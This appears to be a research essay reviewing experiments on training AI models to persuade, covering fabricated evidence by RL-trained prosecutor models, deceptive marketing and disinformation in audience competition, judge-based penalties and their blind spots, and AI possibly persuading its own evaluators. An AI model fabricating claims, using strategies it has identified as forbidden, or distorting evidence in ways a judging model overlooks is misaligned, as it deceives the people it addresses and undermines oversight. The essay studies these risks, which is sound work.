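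Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small models from Alibaba, on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. A neutral juror began at a 50% probability of guilt, while a stubborn one began at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming proof.

Training against the stubborn juror raised Qwen3-4B's average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86, so the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt. Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.37 to the same level. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in nearly every game after this training, compared with 73% of games after training against the neutral juror.

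In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913. The fabrication also carried over to two tasks outside the training data, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving a patient nutrition advice, where Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled.

The researchers also checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. These were either distortive, such as false information, or coercive, such as threats. The number of misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, but this figure is more open to dispute than the count of fabrications because it depends on a debatable list. The 31 acceptable strategies include time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which works through small cues that people may not notice. Several of these would count as manipulation under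 some philosophers' accounts, and Google DeepMind's researchers counted appeals to guilt and fear as manipulative cues. The researchers classed telling the juror what verdict to reach as coercion, although human prosecutors routinely ask for guilty verdicts.

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games and calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the strength of the case, the model and the type of instructions. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe had some of the highest correlations. Logical argument also had a positive correlation, so honest strategies could earn high rewards too, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

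The prosecutor's reward was the same whether or not it knew that it was inventing evidence, and it is unclear how often it knew. The trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising their own fabricated claims as false when shown them alongside the evidence. The models also made more mistakes when questioned in the middle of the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications were hallucinations, meaning that the model failed to notice they were false. The mistakes made outside the trial are better evidence of this, since a model playing a prosecutor might defend a false claim during the trial to help its case.

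The main weakness of the experiment is the juror, a language model told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A human juror would probably have objected to the surveillance video. The model also heard no defence lawyer and couldn't see the list, so the experiment tests what happens when the listener never checks, which is the assumption that makes the formal argument hold exactly.

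### Remedies in the trial game

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce the dishonesty in several ways. The table shows how much each one cut the average number of misaligned strategies per game with the stubborn juror. The penalty was 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that a judging model found.

| Remedy | When measured | Reduction, Qwen3-4B | Reduction, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions listing permitted and forbidden strategies | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
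| The same instructions, plus imitation of the model's own clean arguments | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| The same instructions, plus imitation of clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| The same instructions, plus the penalty | After 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| The same instructions, imitation of GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty | After 200 training steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

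Instructions and good examples helped at first, but the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies once training rewarded only belief change. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, remained somewhat better than the rest. In some games, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument anyway.

The penalty worked better but reduced the gains in persuasion. With instructions and the penalty, belief shift rose by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 76% and 132% after training on belief change alone with the original instructions. Adding imitation of GPT-5.4-mini increased the gains under the penalty to 31.0% and 48.5%. The resulting models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5.

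The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. A judge can often recognise coercion from the wording alone but has to compare a distortion with the evidence. The design of the penalty may also have mattered. It counted each strategy once per game, so the model received the same penalty for six false claims as for one. Penalising each false claim would have rewarded every reduction.

The researchers also trained the models to recognise fabrications. The models became almost perfectly accurate at this, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. A model that can identify a false claim still has no incentive to avoid it if it brings the same reward as a true one.

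The success of the penalty is less certain than the table suggests, because a single model acted as the juror, decided the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. A prosecutor that learned to distort evidence in ways this model overlooked would have appeared honest. Doctoral students who reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, but they saw the verdicts before making their own judgements, and the penalised games they reviewed came from halfway through training.

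### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience, and dishonesty also increased, though less dramatically. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material. Twenty characters played by GPT-4o-mini then chose between two versions of each text. The models learned to imitate the version most characters preferred. Under one of the two training methods, they also learned to predict the characters' comments.

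El and Zou's summary reports three bargains:

- a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing
- a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
- a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour

The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, while the rises in bad behaviour are relative increases from a low starting level. The first two bargains also combine results from different training runs. For example, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The table pairs results from the same run, using the method that included comments.

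| Task and model | Trained version chosen | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
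| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation means about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained it, up from 17. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024, less than the variation El and Zou found when they repeated the measurement. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

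"Disinformation" here means any number that does not appear in the source. The measure caught a post that changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80, but it would also flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a lie without numbers. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the characters by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training still made the texts more popular. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in election statements did not.

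These audiences were simulated, like Wei and colleagues' juror, and they saw only the two competing texts. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They tested one set of Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so the gain carried over to what people say they would buy. But the test covered only 49 products. At a rate of 2.6%, about one of the trained pitches would have been misleading, so deception can hardly explain why people preferred the others.

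### Accuracy in conversations with people

Experiments on people also found that the more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from political conversations. The model rated 81% as more accurate than not.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
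|---|---|---|
| Llama models, with and without the reward model | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 and August 2024 versions | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |
| Llama models, with and without imitation of successful conversations | +0.26 pp (not significant) | +4.89 pp |

Only the first and third comparisons involved training on persuasion results. The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, possibly because it did no more than pick the best of 12 drafts. Instructions reduced it more. Telling the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the most persuasive strategy, reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

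The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be the most persuasive contained an average of 22.1 claims each, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. False claims therefore rose from about one per conversation to between six and seven, close to the increase in the Old Bailey game. But true claims also rose, from about 5 to between 15 and 16.

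False claims could accompany persuasion without causing it. If a model persuades by making many claims, it may run out of good ones and start adding doubtful ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this when they adjusted for the total number of claims, because conditions with more false claims were then no more persuasive. They also instructed the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which could be due to chance ($p=0.157$).

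That last test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. In conversations with ten claims each, that would be about one extra inaccurate claim every four conversations. The result makes it unlikely that this instruction helped much, but it doesn't show how persuasive a model could be if it fabricated freely.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives better evidence on whether people notice inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were associated as strongly as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect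 between conditions, while the total number of claims explained 89%.

These are correlations, and none of the comparisons randomly assigned people to hear a true or a false version of the same claim. Still, they suggest that the formal argument's assumption that listeners can't tell the difference is close to true, at least during a short conversation with a stranger.

Dishonesty may therefore be a by-product of persuasion. Some of the increase in the Old Bailey game may also have been a by-product, since each case had a limited list of evidence and a prosecutor could say more only by inventing it. Wei and colleagues did not adjust for the number of claims when they calculated how well each strategy worked. Even if dishonesty is only a by-product, a system rewarded for persuasion will use false claims as well as true ones if both persuade equally well and true ones are harder to find.

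### Later regret and endorsement after correction

A developer might answer that a better choice of outcome would separate honest persuasion from manipulation. People who were persuaded honestly should still agree after learning everything relevant, while people who were tricked should change their minds or regret what they did.

Endorsement after correction could work in principle. After each conversation, someone would tell listeners which claims were false and what the persuader left out, and the reward would be the change in belief that remained. In the earlier example, the sound evidence would still earn 0.20, while the reward for the fabrication might fall from 0.25 to 0.05, so training would favour the evidence. But whoever writes the correction must already know which claims were false and which omissions mattered, so the reward would depend on a judgement of honesty as well as a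 measured change in belief.

Penalizing the system for later regret would miss some lies, because a woman who never learns that the jobs figure was false has no reason to regret supporting the railway. Regret works like the earlier penalty, with the listener as judge. If each discovered fabrication lowers the system's reward by 0.2, people still have to discover more than a quarter of them for the penalty to outweigh the gain from fabricating. People may learn more over the following months than during the conversation, but the system would also learn to prefer lies that nobody discovers.

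Penalizing regret would also punish some honest persuasion, such as good investment advice followed by a fall in the market. And it would miss harm that people enjoy, such as flattery from a sycophantic chatbot.

The follow-up to the comparison of AI with expert humans measured only people's opinions on the same policies, not whether they regretted changing their minds. A lasting change of opinion could come from good reasons or from an uncorrected mistake. An experiment could test this by correcting the false claims for a random half of the participants and comparing how much each persuader's effect shrank.

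### Who judges honesty

Penalising how a model persuades, for example by deducting reward for each false claim, also requires a judge. False factual claims are the easiest kind of dishonesty to judge. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, automated accuracy ratings of 198 messages correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' ratings. A developer could already use such a system to penalise many false claims at low cost.

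Wei and colleagues found that their judging model couldn't reliably identify fabrications when simply asked to. They had to give it the full list of evidence and make it sort every unsupported claim into categories. Such a list exists for a trial but not for a conversation about immigration or a new railway.

Misleading people with true facts is harder to judge than lying. Suppose a one-sided selection of facts raises belief by 0.24 and a fact-checker never flags it. A penalty on false claims would remove the advantage of fabrication, but the selection would still score higher than the sound evidence, which earns 0.20. The system would then learn to mislead instead of lie. To prevent that, a judge would have to decide which omissions matter, and Google DeepMind found that experts disagree about borderline cases of manipulation.

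Human experts could judge a small sample. If they check 1% of conversations and catch 80% of the fabrications in them, with no false alarms, a penalty above 6.25 would outweigh the fabrication's advantage of 0.05. But such large, rare penalties make the scores very noisy, and a single false alarm would lower an honest message's score by far more than the message could gain. Developers could instead train a judging model on the experts' verdicts. Reinforcement learning would then reward any deceptions that model misses, much as Ye and Benton's models learned to score well with a weak grader, so the experts would have to keep correcting the judging model.

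The lack of a verifier therefore matters much more to a developer who wants to persuade honestly than to one who only wants to persuade. Measuring the effect is enough to train for persuasion, but training for honest persuasion also requires judging the means, which is itself a hard-to-verify task.

Companies can avoid judging honesty by restricting what people train models to do. OpenAI's service for customizing its models rejected El and Zou's election data as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. Such a ban also blocks honest campaigns, and it applies only to models the company controls. El and Zou could still train the two open models on the election task.

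## Limits on what measured feedback can train

A system trained on people's responses practises only the kind of persuasion that produced those responses. According to Premise 5, the resulting skill carries over to dangerous uses, but these uses differ greatly in how much practice they allow. A campaign could send short messages to millions of people, a company could run a chatbot that talks to each user for months, or an AI system could try to win over one particular official or chief executive.

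| Use | Results to learn from | Wait for each result | Do lessons from one person help with the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages to millions | Millions | Seconds for a click, minutes for an opinion | Mostly, since generic messages do about as well as tailored ones |
| Long relationships | One final outcome per user, plus daily signals | Weeks to years | Little evidence |
| One official or executive | One | Until the decision | All lessons must come from other people |

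### Slow feedback from long relationships

A company with 100,000 users can observe 100,000 relationships at once, so it has plenty of trials, but each one is slow. If a relationship takes six months to show results, ten rounds of training take five years. The company also has to work out which of perhaps a hundred conversations caused the result.

A developer could reward a model after each conversation, but early reactions can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11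 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Attachment, by contrast, grew over the weeks. People became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. First-day ratings would therefore have overstated a warm chatbot's lasting appeal and not shown the growing attachment, though they would still have ranked the warm versions above the cold ones.

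Kirk and colleagues' results on attachment don't show that attached users are easier to persuade, though they might be. Attachment may form quickly with a new system. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users saw it in much the same way as their own companions. People who have never used an AI companion might take longer.

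There is little direct evidence on persuasion over many conversations. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each conversation how far it had changed their views. The dataset has no control group, so it can't show how much repetition adds. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been unusually receptive.

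Researchers and commentators have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media build up with repeated exposure, but Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, treat this as an assumption. Even if effects simply add up, fading limits the total. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any effect survives until the next one. The effect after each conversation is then 10, 14 and 15.6 points, and it approaches

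$$\frac{10}{1-0.4}\approx 16.7$$

Most of the gain from repetition comes in the first three months. The total could grow further if part of each effect never faded.

### Persuading one particular person

An attempt to persuade a chief executive produces one result, and nobody can rerun it, because the executive remembers the first attempt. The system has to rely on what it learned from trying to persuade other people.

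Some lessons transfer between people. If they didn't, a message chosen for its average effect in one experiment would fail on new participants, and personal information would help much more than it has so far. Lessons transfer less well between models and between goals. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling models to concentrate on information made some more persuasive and others less so. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures.

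The professional canvassers in the comparison with AI had spent years asking strangers for donations, but they were no better at changing opinions on policy than the amateurs selected by tournament. An AI system might generalise better than people do. Boyi Wei and colleagues' prosecutor carried its habit of fabrication over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, though its listeners there were also language models.

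Unlike a survey participant, an executive can have her staff check the claims, take a week to decide and ask who benefits. A rapid stream of facts, which seems to work on strangers in a 14-minute chat, may be much less effective on her.

An AI system has more chances to practice persuading an official if it already works for her. An assistant that drafts her memos can see which ones she approves, so it could learn from hundreds of small decisions before a large one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that AI systems could influence the people who audit them. Developers already train models on evaluators' approval, which gives those models a lot of practice at persuading evaluators.

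Researchers could test premise 5 directly by training a model on ordinary participants, then measuring its effect on experienced managers making decisions with their own money at stake. Until someone runs such a test, the premise is well supported only for mass persuasion, where models are trained and used on nearly the same task.

### Diminishing returns to size

Making models larger does little for single messages. In the preprint of the study of model size mentioned earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The messages covered ten American political issues. Persuasiveness roughly followed

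$$\text{effect}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{model size})$$

so each tenfold increase in size added the same amount, $b$. Growing from 100 million to 1 billion parameters would help as much as growing from 100 billion to 1 trillion, which costs vastly more. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

The larger models' advantage seemed to come from meeting the basic requirements of the task, which were writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model does that reliably, making it larger helps little. Training on outcomes could still help, because a coherent message is not necessarily the most persuasive one.

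Conversation also gives a model more opportunity to persuade than a single message does. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues' interactive chats did no better than one generic message, and that a technique called motivational interviewing, which draws out people's own reasons for changing, was often the least effective. Conversation may help mainly when the AI uses it to supply more information.

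### Resistance to persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are less gullible than they seem and tend to reject messages that conflict with their interests or existing beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites 59 experiments on political advertising by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. This is also a reason for caution, but it suggests that advertisements have little effect on anyone, rather than that opponents are especially resistant.

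AI has been better than people at changing opponents' minds. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Prior opinions on these policies were therefore a fairly weak defence, at least right after a conversation. However, participants gave up nothing by supporting a policy in a survey, so the result is little evidence about persuasion against someone's interests. Liu and colleagues' quiz is closer to a test of that, because many people followed Claude's wrong answers and lost money by doing so, but they had no strong prior belief to defend.

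Small effects can also decide a close contest. If 5,000 of a million voters switch from one candidate to the other in a two-candidate race, the margin changes by 10,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. Cunningham (2023) adds in *The Paradox of Small Effects* that one advertisement is a tiny share of the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime. Communication could therefore shape most of people's political attitudes even though each piece has very little effect. That influence normally comes from many competing sources, so it is most worrying when one company or government controls a large share of what people see.

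### Exposure and persuasiveness

A persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated how much this matters. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The number of people whose opinion changes lastingly is

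$$\text{people reached}\times\text{share who engage}\times\text{immediate shift}\times\text{share retained}$$

To find out how many people would talk to the chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 wrote at least two messages. For comparison, they considered YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

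| | Chatbot promoted on Meta | YouTube advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 130 million | 42 million |
| Share who engage | 0.88% | 100% |
| Immediate shift | 13 points | 0.13 points |
| Share retained | 38% | 38% |
| People lastingly persuaded | about 57,000 | about 21,000 |

The chatbot's total is larger only because the calculation gives it three times the audience. If both had an audience of 42 million, the chatbot would persuade about 19,000 people, slightly fewer than the advertisement. Getting more people to engage with the chatbot would raise its total more than making it more persuasive. If its effect rose by half, its total in the table would rise to about 86,000, but if 10% of people engaged, the total would reach 650,000.

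Chen and colleagues put the cost of each person persuaded at $48 to $74 for a chatbot, depending on how they recruited people, and $100 for the advertisement. The comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how much of a video's survey effect would survive in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would cut the advertisement's cost to about $7 per person and raise the number of people it persuades to 294,000. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect. They also counted changes of opinion about a policy as votes, which makes both methods look better.

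Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A message that persuades 1% of 3 million viewers changes 30,000 minds, while one that persuades 2% of 30,000 viewers changes 600.

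This argument weakens the case for fearing a slightly more persuasive chatbot, but measured feedback is still just as much of a concern, because exposure is easy to measure and platforms already train their feeds to increase it. A campaign could reward one model for getting people to start a conversation and another for how that conversation turns out.

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit anyone. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. If a tenth of them had one conversation in which the model favoured one side of an issue, and it lastingly persuaded 5% of those users, about 600,000 people would change their minds. An undisclosed campaign on that scale would risk discovery, and users who had not asked for an argument might ignore it.

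### Who could train on outcomes

Large platforms are best placed to train persuasion on measured outcomes because they have an audience, have records of what people do, and can run randomized tests. AI companies have conversations and ratings but usually can't see what users later buy or how they vote. Some campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Campaigns can pay for surveys, but they rarely get election results.

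Small groups can afford to make an open model more persuasive, but they can't easily buy an audience. The UK AI Security Institute has refused to share its labelled conversations, which may slow these groups down, but they could pay for their own.

Governments may not need measured feedback to influence people with AI. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect durable changes in public opinion to remain difficult. They think AI will matter most by making monitoring and content production easier for groups with few resources, and by letting states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into the models. Narratives built into a model influence people through its answers to every user, even if nobody measures the effect.

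### Consent, access, rivals and wary audiences

Rules on consent have had limited success. They didn't stop the Zurich researchers from experimenting on Reddit users without consent, and the outcry came only after the researchers had collected their data. Companies also routinely test changes on their users without recruiting them for a study.

Platforms can use identity checks to keep out AI accounts, but Reddit's defences didn't stop the Zurich accounts. AI companies can refuse requests, as OpenAI did with El and Zou's election data, but in the first of Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI never refused to argue for the assigned side.

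Rival persuaders could cancel each other out if they were equally capable and reached the same people. None of the experiments described here had AI systems argue both sides to the same person, so the size of this effect is unknown. Competition also protects people less in private conversations. A rival campaign can answer a television advertisement, but it doesn't know what a chatbot told someone, and a fraudster's victim may never hear an opposing argument. Even in an open contest, the companies that supply both sides' models could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

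Chen and colleagues tested whether people discount arguments they know come from a machine by having the chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. The difference in its effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.02 after five weeks, neither distinguishable from zero. The label alone did not protect participants, though people may grow warier with experience.

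Repetition can increase resistance. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and hard to follow, and became less likely to support action. Those who trusted it found them easier to read and became more supportive. Fatigue may therefore protect doubters from a campaign that sends everyone the same messages, but a system that tracked each person's responses could learn to stop messaging doubters and keep messaging everyone else.
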